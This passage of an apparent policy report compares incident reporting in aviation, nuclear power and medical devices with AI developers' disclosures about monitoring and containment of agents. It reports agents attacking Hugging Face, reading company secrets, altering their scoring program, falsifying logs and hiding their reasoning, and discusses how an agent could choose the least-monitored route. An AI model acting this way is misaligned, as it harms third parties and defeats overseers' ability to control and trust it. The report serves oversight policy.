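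Many sponsors miss the deadline. DeVito and Goldacre found that only 1,722 of 4,209 trials, or 40.9 percent, had reported their results on time, so 59.1 percent had not. More recently, BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reported that, according to the FDA's own records, 29.6 percent of the trials had failed to meet their reporting requirements. This doesn't show that non-compliance halved, because a trial that reported late counts as non-compliant in the first figure but may not in the second.

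The rules clarifying the duty to report trial results took effect in 2017, according to the FDA. On March 30, 2026, the FDA (2026) wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results or had not completed quality checks. The messages were reminders that asked for voluntary compliance. The figures strongly suggest that sponsors often neglect a legal duty when they don't expect anyone to enforce it, though some may have had trouble with the paperwork.

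We found no comparable public registry of AI safety tests, so readers cannot check OpenAI's six reports on concerning behaviour against a full list. Outsiders also cannot calculate how many of the confidential summaries of internal use that California requires arrive late or not at all, as DeVito and Goldacre did for clinical trial results.

### Where the comparison fails

Engineers in the older industries use accepted measures of failure. FAA guidance for airliners treats a catastrophic failure as sufficiently unlikely if its probability is around one in a billion per flight hour or less. Manufacturers can approach this figure by combining independent parts. If two sensors fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰). Boeing gave up this protection when it let MCAS act on one sensor.

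AI developers can't rely on the same arithmetic. Two monitors that each catch 72 percent of misbehaviour would together miss about 8 percent (0.28 × 0.28) if their errors were independent. If both monitors run on closely related models, they may overlook the same things, and the combined miss rate could stay close to 28 percent. A developer would have to test the monitors together to measure the combined rate, and the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour planted in the test.

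Aircraft and reactors also change more slowly than AI models. A nuclear exercise every two years makes sense because much of the plant and its equipment will be the same at the next one. Anthropic and OpenAI rebuilt much of their monitoring within weeks in the summer of 2026, so a containment test from January could be out of date by August.

The FAA requires a new type certificate when a redesign is so extensive that the agency would have to re-examine nearly everything. A rule for AI could likewise require a new test after a large enough change in a model or its access. Someone would have to decide what counts as large enough, as the FAA did when it approved the 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s instead of requiring a new one.

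Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers publish how long each generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They concede that the comparison would not measure safety, since a long review can be a poor one. But it could show whether developers are replacing models faster than anyone can examine them.

The hardest difference to overcome is that an AI model, unlike a valve, may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR raised this concern about Claude Opus 4.6. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a UN panel's finding that agents in OpenAI's July tests altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. Evaluators therefore need records that the agent cannot edit.

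Nuclear exercises have a milder version of the problem, since the staff know that inspectors are watching and may recognise the scenario. In an AI exercise, evaluators could test the staff separately by replacing the model with a simple scripted program and timing how long the staff take to revoke its access. They would need another test of whether a capable model could avoid setting off the alarm.

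## What aviation, nuclear power and medicine publish after a failure

An emergency exercise can only test failures that its planners thought of. When something else goes wrong, all three industries have rules about who must report it, how quickly, and what the public eventually gets to read. Aviation publishes the most evidence and does not let the manufacturer run the investigation. Medicine has a large public database of harm, but it has always been far from complete.

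### Independent investigation of air accidents

Countries investigate air accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, first adopted the annex in 1951, according to the foreword to a superseded edition, *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2001).

The country where an aircraft accident happens normally runs the investigation. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary from the international pilots' federation, explains that each country must have an investigation authority independent of its aviation regulator. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built, registered and operated can each send a representative. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the investigation's sole purpose is to prevent more accidents, so investigators don't assign blame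 or liability.

Annex 13 sets a timetable for what they produce:

- **Within 30 days:** a preliminary report of the established facts. Investigators should publish it if the accident has drawn heightened public attention.
- **Before the final report:** a draft for the participating countries, which have 30 days to comment and can ask for 60. Investigators should append any comments they reject.
- **Within 12 months, if possible:** a public final report with the facts, the analysis, the causes and safety recommendations.
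- **On each anniversary, if the final report is late:** a public statement on progress and any safety issues found so far.

Appending the comments is a good idea that AI evaluators could copy. METR did something similar when it published both versions of its review of Anthropic's sabotage report.

Countries often miss these deadlines or publish nothing. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that for accidents from 2019 to 2023, investigators had completed only 63 percent of reports as required. The share ranged from 81 percent in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, to 19 percent in Africa.

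### What US investigators release

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires an aircraft's operator to notify the board immediately after an accident or a listed serious incident. Many of the listed incidents need not involve an injury, such as an in-flight fire, a flight control failure, an airliner landing on the wrong runway, and some cases in which pilots had to obey an automatic warning to avoid a collision.

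The list also includes damage of more than $25,000 to someone else's property. The damage threshold in California's definition of catastrophic AI risk is $1 billion, which is 40,000 times as high.

The operator must keep all its records about the event, including internal memoranda, until the board says otherwise. An AI version of this rule would cover the agents' logs and staff messages about whether to stop the agents.

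The board then opens a public file called a docket. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public docket* requires it to contain factual information about the accident, and the board adds material as it becomes available. For example, a floatplane crashed in Mutiny Bay, Washington, on September 4, 2022. The NTSB (2023) opened the docket 362 days later, while still investigating, with more than 500 pages of maintenance records, laboratory examinations, interview transcripts and other evidence. An engineer who doubts the board's eventual conclusion can use this material to argue for a different one.

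No 2026 AI incident has a comparable public file. The closest is the lightly redacted transcript Anthropic released of its malicious-package case, but Anthropic chose and redacted the transcript itself.

Releasing raw evidence can also expose material that the law keeps private. A UPS cargo plane crashed in Louisville, Kentucky, in 2025, killing 15 people. Investigators made images of the sound frequencies in the cockpit recording to try to identify a ringing sound, and the NTSB put the images in the public docket. US law prohibits the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio, but Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026) reports that a man who said he knew nothing about audio used AI tools to turn the images back into sound in about ten minutes.

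The NTSB took its whole docket system offline while it examined the scope of the problem, according to its *Docket Status*. It soon restored most of the dockets but kept 41 under review. AI developers would face the same risk if they published logs, because a detail that looks harmless now may reveal more to a better model later. The NTSB's response also shows that an agency can correct such a mistake and still publish dockets.

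### Near misses

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

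NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts the origin of the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA has run it since 1976, because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Anyone in aviation can report a mistake or hazard. NASA's analysts remove whatever could identify the person, then put the most useful reports in a public database. If a report suggests a wider hazard, they alert an organisation that can fix it. They have received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports.

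The FAA (2021) promises people who report that it will not use their reports in enforcement, except where the reports concern crimes or accidents. It can also waive the penalty for a violation it learns about some other way. According to NASA, the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, the person filed a report within 10 days, and they had not been found guilty of another violation in the previous five years.

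AI companies have no shared system like this. OpenAI's new process for staff to report safety issues internally is closer to what the other airline had in 1974, although OpenAI has also promised to publish some cases. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) observed that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harm from deployed systems but not near misses. The paper proposed that developers report to governments, selected independent experts and one another. A developer would see the others' reports only if it contributed its own.

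The proposal would address the failure that led to the TWA crash, since a warning would reach other developers. It would do less for the public, who would not receive the warnings. NASA serves both the industry and the public by removing names from reports, but that would be harder in AI. There are thousands of airline crews and only a handful of frontier developers, so readers could often guess which company a report was about.

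### Nuclear notices within hours

US nuclear plants report in two stages, first by telephone and later in writing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* sets the deadlines for the call to the NRC:

| Deadline | Examples of what a plant must report |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | A declared emergency; an authorised emergency departure from the plant's operating limits |
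| 4 hours | The start of a shutdown that the operating limits require; an unplanned automatic shutdown of a running reactor; a safety event about which the plant intends to issue a news release |
| 8 hours | A seriously degraded safety barrier; a fault that could have prevented safe shutdown; a major loss of emergency communications |

A fault that could have prevented safe shutdown is a near miss, and a nuclear plant must report it even if the reactor never needed shutting down. During an event, the plant must also immediately report how well its response is working and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The requirement to report what is not understood would suit AI well. By late June, OpenAI's staff had seen unexpected behaviour from agents but had not yet worked out what it meant.

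A nuclear plant must then file a written report within 60 days of discovering the event. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensee event report system* requires a narrative that a knowledgeable reader unfamiliar with the plant can follow. It must include the times of events, the cause of each failure if known, how staff discovered it, which backup systems were available, and any similar events at the plant. If a safety system stopped working, the plant must estimate how long it took to restore it. The report must also give the name and telephone number of someone at the plant who can answer questions.

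A nuclear plant need not report a safety system activation that "results from and is part of a pre-planned sequence during testing". The exception does not cover unplanned activations during a test. The AI Kill Switch Act would exclude anything that happens during structured testing. Under the nuclear wording, a model's attack on its assigned practice target would be exempt, but its attack on Hugging Face would not.

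### One event from first notice to final report

On January 30, 2012, an insulator broke on the equipment supplying outside electricity to Unit 2 of the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois. The plant lost one of the three phases of its supply, and the reactor shut down automatically. But the protective relays did not recognise the fault, so important safety equipment stayed connected to the bad supply. After about eight minutes, operators worked out what was wrong and disconnected the supply by hand. The emergency diesel generators then started.

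The plant declared the lowest class of emergency and notified the NRC, which posts such notices online. The written report, due by March 30, covered both the broken insulator and the gap in the relays' design. Without waiting for the report, the NRC sent all operators an information notice on March 1 describing the weakness, and on July 27 it required them to explain how their own plants would detect a lost phase.

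The useful finding was that the relays, a kind of monitor, worked as designed but had not been designed for this fault. Anthropic similarly reported that its new offline monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case, but no regulator then asked the other developers whether their monitors would have missed it too.

The NRC may stop requiring some early notices. In June 2024, its staff asked the commissioners to approve a proposal, *Reporting Requirements for Nonemergency Events at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), that would drop several of them. According to an NRC summary, these include the eight-hour notice for faults that could have prevented a safety system from working. Staff had earlier warned that cutting some notices could "unacceptably degrade" the agency's awareness of significant events and make those events less visible to the public. The commissioners had not decided by June 2026,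 judging by the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2024 Commission Papers*, and the notices were still mandatory in July.

### Medical devices and the missing reports

Medical device manufacturers must report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning, from any source, that a device may have caused a death or serious injury (Code of Federal Regulations, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again, even if no one was hurt.

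FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets a deadline of five working days for the most urgent cases, in which the company needs to act to prevent a serious public health risk. Hospitals have 10 working days, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. They report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but normally report serious injuries only to the manufacturer.

When a medical device fails, its own manufacturer investigates. Of the three industries, medicine is the closest to current practice in AI and has the least reliable public record.

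For decades the public could search these reports in a database called MAUDE. The FDA warned users not to calculate rates of harm from it, because many events go unreported and nobody knows how often people use each device. In 1986, before hospitals had a legal duty to report, Congress's auditors estimated that fewer than 1 percent of device problems in hospitals were reported to the FDA. The share today is unknown. A device with 100 reports could have caused a few hundred problems or many thousands, and reports could rise because the device has become more dangerous or because hospitals are reporting more of the problems they see.

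Some reports of medical device problems reached the FDA but not the public. Starting in the late 1990s, the agency let certain manufacturers send it summaries of well-known problems, which it kept in an internal database instead of its public database, MAUDE. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal database since 2016. For surgical staplers in 2016, MAUDE had 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions, while the internal database had nearly 10,000 malfunction reports.

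The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and published about 5.7 million of the old reports. In 2021 it put surgical staplers for internal use under stricter regulation. The agency had held much of the evidence for years but moved to tighten the rules only around the time the public found out. This is a reason for concern about relying on confidential AI reports to a state office.

In March 2026 the FDA launched a system that combines its separate databases. The agency planned to move device reports into it in May. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the system would show reports in real time. In June the device consultant Chen (2026) described it as the main public source for device reports. Faster publication will help, but events that nobody reported will still be missing.

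When a company corrects or withdraws a medical device to reduce a health risk, it must normally tell the FDA within 10 working days. Companies start most recalls themselves, though the FDA can order one. The agency publishes recalls, sorts them into three classes by seriousness, and identifies the affected models and batches. OpenAI said on July 28 that it had deactivated its model, but another version was still running. A similar list of affected versions would have made its statement easier to trust.

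### The Hugging Face attack beside the older systems

The table compares these systems with the public record of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Question | US air accident | US nuclear event | US device harm | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | NTSB, independent of the FAA | The plant, with NRC inspectors able to check | The manufacturer, with FDA oversight | OpenAI and Hugging Face separately, plus evaluators whom OpenAI invited |
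| How soon does the public hear? | Preliminary report in about 30 days, final report in a year or more | Notice usually within days, written report after about two months | After the report reaches the FDA, often a month or more | Hugging Face after 3 days; OpenAI a day after linking its agents to the attack, with a full account 36 days later |
| Do near misses count? | Yes, some by law and others through NASA | Yes | Yes, if a repeat would probably cause serious harm | OpenAI disclosed its May and June warnings only in August |
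| Does the public get raw evidence? | Yes, in a docket, but no cockpit audio | Detailed reports, but no docket | Individual reports without patients' names | Written accounts, but no public docket found |

OpenAI does fairly well on speed. It published its full account on August 26, which would have met the nuclear industry's 60-day deadline even counting from the security alert on June 27. An air accident investigation usually takes much longer.

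The larger difference is in what must be reported in the first few hours. OpenAI's on-call staff decided in June to let the test continue, and they did not have to tell anyone outside the company. Under a rule like the NRC's, they might have had to telephone a regulator two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The regulator might have agreed with their decision, but someone with no stake in finishing the test could have asked what the agents were doing.

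OpenAI also decided what went into its account. Hugging Face could publish evidence from its own systems, which made it a useful check on OpenAI, but it could not see the earlier warnings on OpenAI's network. An accident investigator would have had access to both sets of records.

### Does this reporting make people safer?

Incident reporting probably prevents accidents, but the evidence is much better for individual cases than for the size of the effect. NASA credits its reporting system with a part in several important changes, including the 1981 rule that bans non-essential conversation in the cockpit during critical parts of a flight. NASA is not a neutral judge of its own programme, but it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

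The accident figures are consistent with published investigations making flying safer. IATA reports one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights from 2012 to 2016 and one for every 5.6 million from 2021 to 2025, a fall of about 38 percent in the rate. But aircraft, training and airports also changed over that period, and IATA's figures cannot isolate the effect of published investigations.

Comparing regions does not settle the question either. Africa has the lowest share of properly completed investigations and the highest accident rate, 9.37 per million flights, but the other regions show no such pattern. The Commonwealth of Independent States completed the most investigations, yet its airlines had about 12 times the accident rate of those in North Asia, where investigators completed 67 percent. The comparison is rough because IATA groups investigations by where the accident happened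 and accident rates by where the airline is registered. Poor countries may simply have trouble paying for either safe airports or good investigators.

Prompt publication can also fail to prevent the next accident. Indonesian investigators published their preliminary report on the first Boeing 737 MAX crash 30 days after it happened. They described how a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft a day earlier and landed safely. Airlines kept flying the MAX, and the second crash came less than four months after the report.

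The Byron case in nuclear power and the surgical stapler case in medicine show that reports can lead a regulator to act, but not how many accidents or injuries the action prevented. Nobody has run an experiment in which some airlines or reactors publish their failures and others do not, and a government probably wouldn't allow one.

There is already a small piece of evidence that one AI developer's disclosure can help another find incidents. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted the search in which Anthropic found its own.

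## Reasons for keeping control details secret

A disclosure that helps another developer could also help an attacker or a later AI model. In October, Anthropic said it doesn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Lawyers also cite liability, and Charnock and colleagues cite the danger of speeding up rivals.

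### Security

A description of a monitor also reveals something about what the monitor misses, and a company can't retract the description once it is published. AI developers, unlike banks and power plants, also have to worry that a model may read about its own monitoring in its training data or online. Anthropic gave this reason in April for redacting the fuller account of its monitoring's weaknesses. The worry is realistic, because agents that try to hide what they do could use a list of gaps in their monitoring. Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, quotes Sam Manning of GovAI as saying that the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to cover their tracks and modify the transcripts of their reasoning.

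Cryptographers usually answer this kind of argument by assuming that an attacker knows how a system works and keeping only the key secret. When a monitor samples agent runs at random, its choice of runs is something like a key. If a company announces that it examines a random 25 percent of runs, an agent still can't tell whether its own run is one of them, so knowing the rate doesn't improve its chances of avoiding the monitor.

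The case for keeping monitoring rates secret is stronger when the rates differ from one kind of traffic to another. Suppose a company examines everything on routes that carry 90 percent of its traffic, and 0.2 percent of the rest. Its overall coverage is about 90 percent, but an agent that knows the rate for each route can choose one where only 0.2 percent is examined. The company could publish both rates without saying which routes have the lower one. Readers would then know the worst case, but an agent would have to search for those routes and might trigger an alarm while searching.

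Keeping details from the public also does little to keep them from agents inside the company. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets on its own systems, none of which it had published. An agent that works on the company's code may be able to learn more about the monitoring than any outside reader could.

Sharing the details in confidence has helped defenders. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their misuse classifiers. The testers found weaknesses, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. But everyone who holds the details becomes a target. *Update on Security at METR* (METR, 2026) describes this year's attacks on METR's systems as near misses.

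### Liability

According to the design firm ZURB, a lawyer told TechCrunch that an overly specific promise can become a deceptive-marketing claim when the company fails to keep it. For example, if a company takes 70 minutes to stop a misbehaving agent, a court can measure that it broke a promise to do so within an hour, but the company probably hasn't broken a promise to act "promptly".

Companies have some reason to fear such claims. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, discusses a lawsuit in which eight state attorneys general accuse OpenAI of deceiving consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. The court has not yet tested the allegations. Because they concern what OpenAI told people, the states could win without proving that the model was dangerous. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who can also sue over misleading statements.

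Lawyers are right to be wary of guarantees, but a company can be precise without giving one. A statement such as "in our March drill, staff revoked the agent's permissions in 42 minutes" stays true even if the next attempt takes three hours. A company can also say that a figure is a target, as OpenAI did when it said it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

Guidelight's scores suggest that developers get credit for describing steps they have already taken, which carries less legal risk than promising to take them. ZURB reports that OpenAI had the highest score for its containment plan, 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused real work and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta scored lowest, which supports the inference that Anthropic's 0 was for containment.

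Saying nothing has its own legal risks. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, advises companies to document their risk controls, because jurors may see an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. Law360's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents A 'Warning Shot' For Cos. Everywhere* also predicts that companies using advanced agents will be more widely expected to take reasonable protective measures. These are good arguments for having a containment plan but weaker ones for publishing it, since a company could keep the plan private and produce it in court.

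Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that opacity about safety measures also makes it hard to verify companies' claims or establish who is liable. A company's lawyer may consider that an advantage, but it can leave accident victims to bear the losses.

One proposed solution is strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm their systems cause even if they had been careful. Vague wording would then protect developers less, because victims would not have to prove a broken promise or carelessness. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea*, warns that strict liability might not work and could curtail open-source AI.

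It is hard to tell how much liability influences what companies publish. Anthropic did not include it among the reasons it gave in October, and no public statement from another developer citing it has turned up. Still, the cautious wording of the companies' documents fits the lawyers' account. xAI says it "may" take its emergency steps, and Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as public goals rather than hard commitments.

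### Trade secrets

A full account of how a company monitors its agents would reveal what work the agents do. Charnock and colleagues accept that such an account could expose research methods, and that figures on computing power could reveal a new training run to competitors well before the model's release. A company that has spent years finding a better way to train models has a fair claim to keep it secret.

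One proposal is to publish summaries, or to release sensitive details after a short delay. Companies already publish some of this information when it suits them. OpenAI disclosed that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training of new versions of Codex. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive on average. A competitor learns more about how the company does research from either statement than it would from a single coverage figure.

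The case for secrecy is weakest for safety methods. If a competitor copies a company's better monitor, the company loses a small advantage, but everyone else is safer. Cotra says that researchers at AI companies already study one another's system cards and risk reports to learn how to approach problems such as monitoring, but that these documents rarely give enough practical detail to be as useful as they could be.

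### Competition

Disclosing internal progress can harm the public as well as the developer. If a developer reveals that it has moved much of its computing power to internal AI research, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, leaving less time for safety. In November, Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

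Almost any evidence of progress might speed up another developer. In this case the main news came out anyway. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast, which alone could alarm a rival. The redactions more likely protected details of how Anthropic achieved the speed-up. They may well have been justified, but the public can't judge that without seeing what Anthropic removed.

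The argument that disclosure helps competitors barely applies to control details. For example, a rival can't build a stronger model by learning when Anthropic last practised shutting down its agents.

### Embarrassment

Companies rarely cite embarrassment as a reason for secrecy, though it may explain much of it. Charnock and colleagues make a respectable version of the argument. They warn that a company that has to publish whatever it finds may look less hard for problems, and that a company could use a rival's weaker practices to excuse its own. For both reasons, a confidential review may be franker than a public one.

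This argument supports giving a company time to fix a problem before the public learns of it, but not keeping the problem secret permanently, since that would most benefit the companies with the weakest controls.

### Tiered disclosure

Charnock and colleagues propose addressing most of these concerns with tiered disclosure, which the NRC uses for security findings. The public would get a summary, while trusted evaluators and regulators would get the details through secure channels like those auditors use.

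The proposal leaves open who decides what goes in the summary, though Charnock and colleagues expect developers to decide for now. Anthropic's agreement with METR limits the company's discretion a little because, according to Neely, METR can state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Such a statement can alert readers to a dispute but doesn't settle it.

Someone must also be able to act on confidential findings. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR is unusually frank about how little power an evaluator may have. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could each have left the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information. METR mentioned their redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible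 nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR made some of these concessions because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to block the whole report. But a company with something serious to hide could have withdrawn, and the public might never have known it had taken part.

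### Confidential reviews of nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry has used confidential reviews for more than four decades. Its operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade what they find. The public doesn't see the grades, but the industry's chief executives have compared them at closed meetings. INPO used these comparisons, which METR avoided, to put pressure on the worst performers.

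Three outside forces give that pressure its weight:

- **Shared liability.** Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds a plant's own insurance, every operator has to contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, that comes to roughly $15 billion. Each operator therefore has money at stake in how well the others run their plants.
- **Insurers.** The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. An operator can't withdraw from the reviews as quietly or cheaply as a company could have left METR's exercise.
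- **A regulator.** The NRC can shut a plant down, and it can read INPO's reports even though the public can't.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the regulator matters, because confidential review there led to major changes only after the regulator closed the plant. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the top two executives left within months.

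The record since then is good but not perfect. US reactors had far fewer emergency shutdowns by the late 1990s than in 1980, though the NRC also tightened its oversight in those years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had grown for years without INPO or the NRC noticing.

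Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have very little of this structure around them:

| What supports INPO | What the five AI companies have |
|---|---|
| Each operator helps pay for the others' accidents | None found; each company faces only its own claims |
| The insurer requires membership and considers the grades | None found |
| The regulator can read the reports and stop a plant | In part: EU officials can demand information, test models and impose fines, but only for models on the European market |

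The European regulator has already received some confidential information. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident to the EU's AI Office, and that EU law lets regulators share such information with their American counterparts. LawAI also warns that the reporting duty has important limits. No American regulator has the power to halt a company's internal use of a model the way the NRC halted Peach Bottom.

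INPO's example provides only limited support for confidential review in AI, because its secrecy worked alongside penalties that AI companies don't face. Without those penalties, public disclosure has to supply more of the pressure on companies.

### Cotra's case for public evidence

Even a powerful regulator would not fully resolve Cotra's objection to secrecy. Nobody has agreed rules for deciding whether an AI system might try to escape human control, whereas accountants audit a company's books by agreed rules and INPO's reviewers know what a well-run control room looks like. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor who declares the risk "low" is therefore making a scientific judgement that other scientists may dispute, and they need the evidence to do so.

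Cotra expects public evidence to help companies too, because legal and social barriers make it hard for them to share details privately. It would also bring in scientists who stand to lose from a catastrophe but would gain much less from faster progress than company employees would.

The investigations of 2026 give her argument some support. Gioino reports that Alan Chan of GovAI called the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable". If so, two competent teams could read the same logs and disagree about what happened.

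Publishing control details can show attackers how a monitor works. It can also spoil the evidence, since a model that has read about a test may behave differently when tested. The best answer to Cotra is to let several independent teams examine the same confidential evidence and publish their conclusions separately. If they disagreed, readers would learn that the question was still open. According to Neely, Anthropic says it wants several evaluators to have its deepest level of access and each publish their own analysis.

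Several evaluation teams would be better than one evaluator, but they would have to be independent of one another as well as of the company. Evaluators who trained together and share the same assumptions could all miss the same flaw, as could two monitors built on related models. Outside scientists are more likely to notice it, but only if they can read the evidence.

Cotra concedes that investigators can't publish everything. METR described its methods in its report on the Hugging Face attack but did not release its prompts or code. Her argument is strongest for claims that depend heavily on judgement, such as whether a model can hide its goals, and weaker for facts that can be established without a new science, such as when a company last held a drill.

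### What each reason protects

Each reason justifies withholding some facts, but companies can easily stretch it to cover others.

| Reason | What it can protect | What it cannot protect |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How a monitor works, its unfixed weaknesses, which routes it examines least | That a plan exists, the date of the last drill, overall and lowest coverage |
| Liability | Refusing to guarantee future performance | Accurate statements about what the company has done or measured |
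| Trade secrets | Training methods, computing budgets, where agents work in the research process | That a plan exists, the date of the last drill, total coverage |
| Competition | Evidence of how a company is speeding up its research | Almost anything about control |
| Embarrassment | A short delay while the company fixes a problem | Permanent silence |

A company can say whether it has a containment plan without publishing any of the plan's contents. Answering that question is most likely to harm a company that has no plan. Charnock and colleagues go further, listing a developer's planned responses to concerning behaviour among four disclosures that offer significant benefits at minimal risk.

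The date of the last drill is just as safe to publish. Nuclear plants announce their drills in advance, though an AI company should probably wait until afterwards so that the model and the staff can't prepare. A company that has never held a drill might be embarrassed to admit it, but an attacker would gain little from knowing the date of a past one.

Coverage is the hardest case because a detailed breakdown could help an agent find the least monitored route. Publishing only the overall rate and the lowest rate on any route would avoid most of that danger. Anthropic's August report went further, giving a separate rate for each kind of traffic. OpenAI's August account said only that its earlier monitoring of internal coding agents covered "a large majority" of their use, and none of the five reasons for secrecy explains why it couldn't have given the percentage.

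## What a checkable disclosure would contain

Suppose OpenAI had published the percentage. A reader who knew that monitoring had covered, say, 93 percent of the use of internal coding agents would still not know what OpenAI counted as use, which weeks the figure described, or whether anyone outside the company had seen the records. A claim about control has to pass seven tests before an outsider can check it. It needs:

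- a defined scope, meaning the models and uses it covers
- a number with its denominator, such as "900,000 of 1,000,000 runs"
- a method that another team could repeat
- the dates it covers
- a named person who is responsible for it
- a condition that would show it to be false
- someone outside the company with enough access to look

### Precise claims that still fall short

Even a precise number can be impossible to check if the developer doesn't state what it covers. Anthropic reported that its July search for incidents covered 141,006 test runs. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) asked the company which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered. If Anthropic had stated this in July, an employee or a testing partner might have noticed sooner that the search had missed the transcripts of a fourth incident.

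Anthropic had done better in its *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025), which is mainly about Claude Opus 4 but sets out the conditions under which its argument would also cover a later model. Anthropic then applied those conditions and found that Opus 4.1 met them but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Readers therefore knew not to rely on the report for those two models.

A disclosure that covered only released models would leave out some of the most important use. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it.

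A disclosure should state the period each claim covers, because the publication date can be much later. METR put the window for its Frontier Risk Report, February 16 to March 16, at the top of the summary it published in May. Anthropic's August report had a cutoff one month before publication. Zvi remarks that a one-month gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. That is fair, given how much the companies changed their monitoring within weeks last summer.

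The idea of a named person comes from Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline for a law. The law would require each large developer to name a corporate officer with primary responsibility for its safety framework and to certify publicly that it complies. It would also ban false statements about compliance. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) explains that the ban would create a clear violation, so existing whistleblower protections would apply to employees who report one. But the outline ties most of its duties to deployment, so it might not cover a model used only inside the company, and it gives companies 30 days to correct a violation.

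One officer can sign a false statement without knowing it is false. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with an international ban on certain AI research, some of which would also suit ordinary disclosures. For example, a company could have five or more employees from different divisions sign each statement independently. It could then disclose a false coverage figure only if every signer cooperated or did not know the figure was false.

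Scher also recommends strong incentives for whistleblowers, citing the US securities regulator, which pays them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The same share of California's maximum fine of $1 million would be $100,000 to $300,000. That probably wouldn't tempt an employee whose company shares are worth far more, so the fines would have to be larger for this method to work.

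Access is the hardest of the seven tests to meet. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors need deep, secure access to non-public information, because letting companies assess themselves has a mixed record in other industries. Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders without access can confirm little beyond what a developer chooses to tell them. They still think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a false written report can be used against the company. But that deterrent works only if someone discovers the falsehood, and discovering a false claim about internal agents usually requires the access that outsiders lack.

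### The arithmetic of detection

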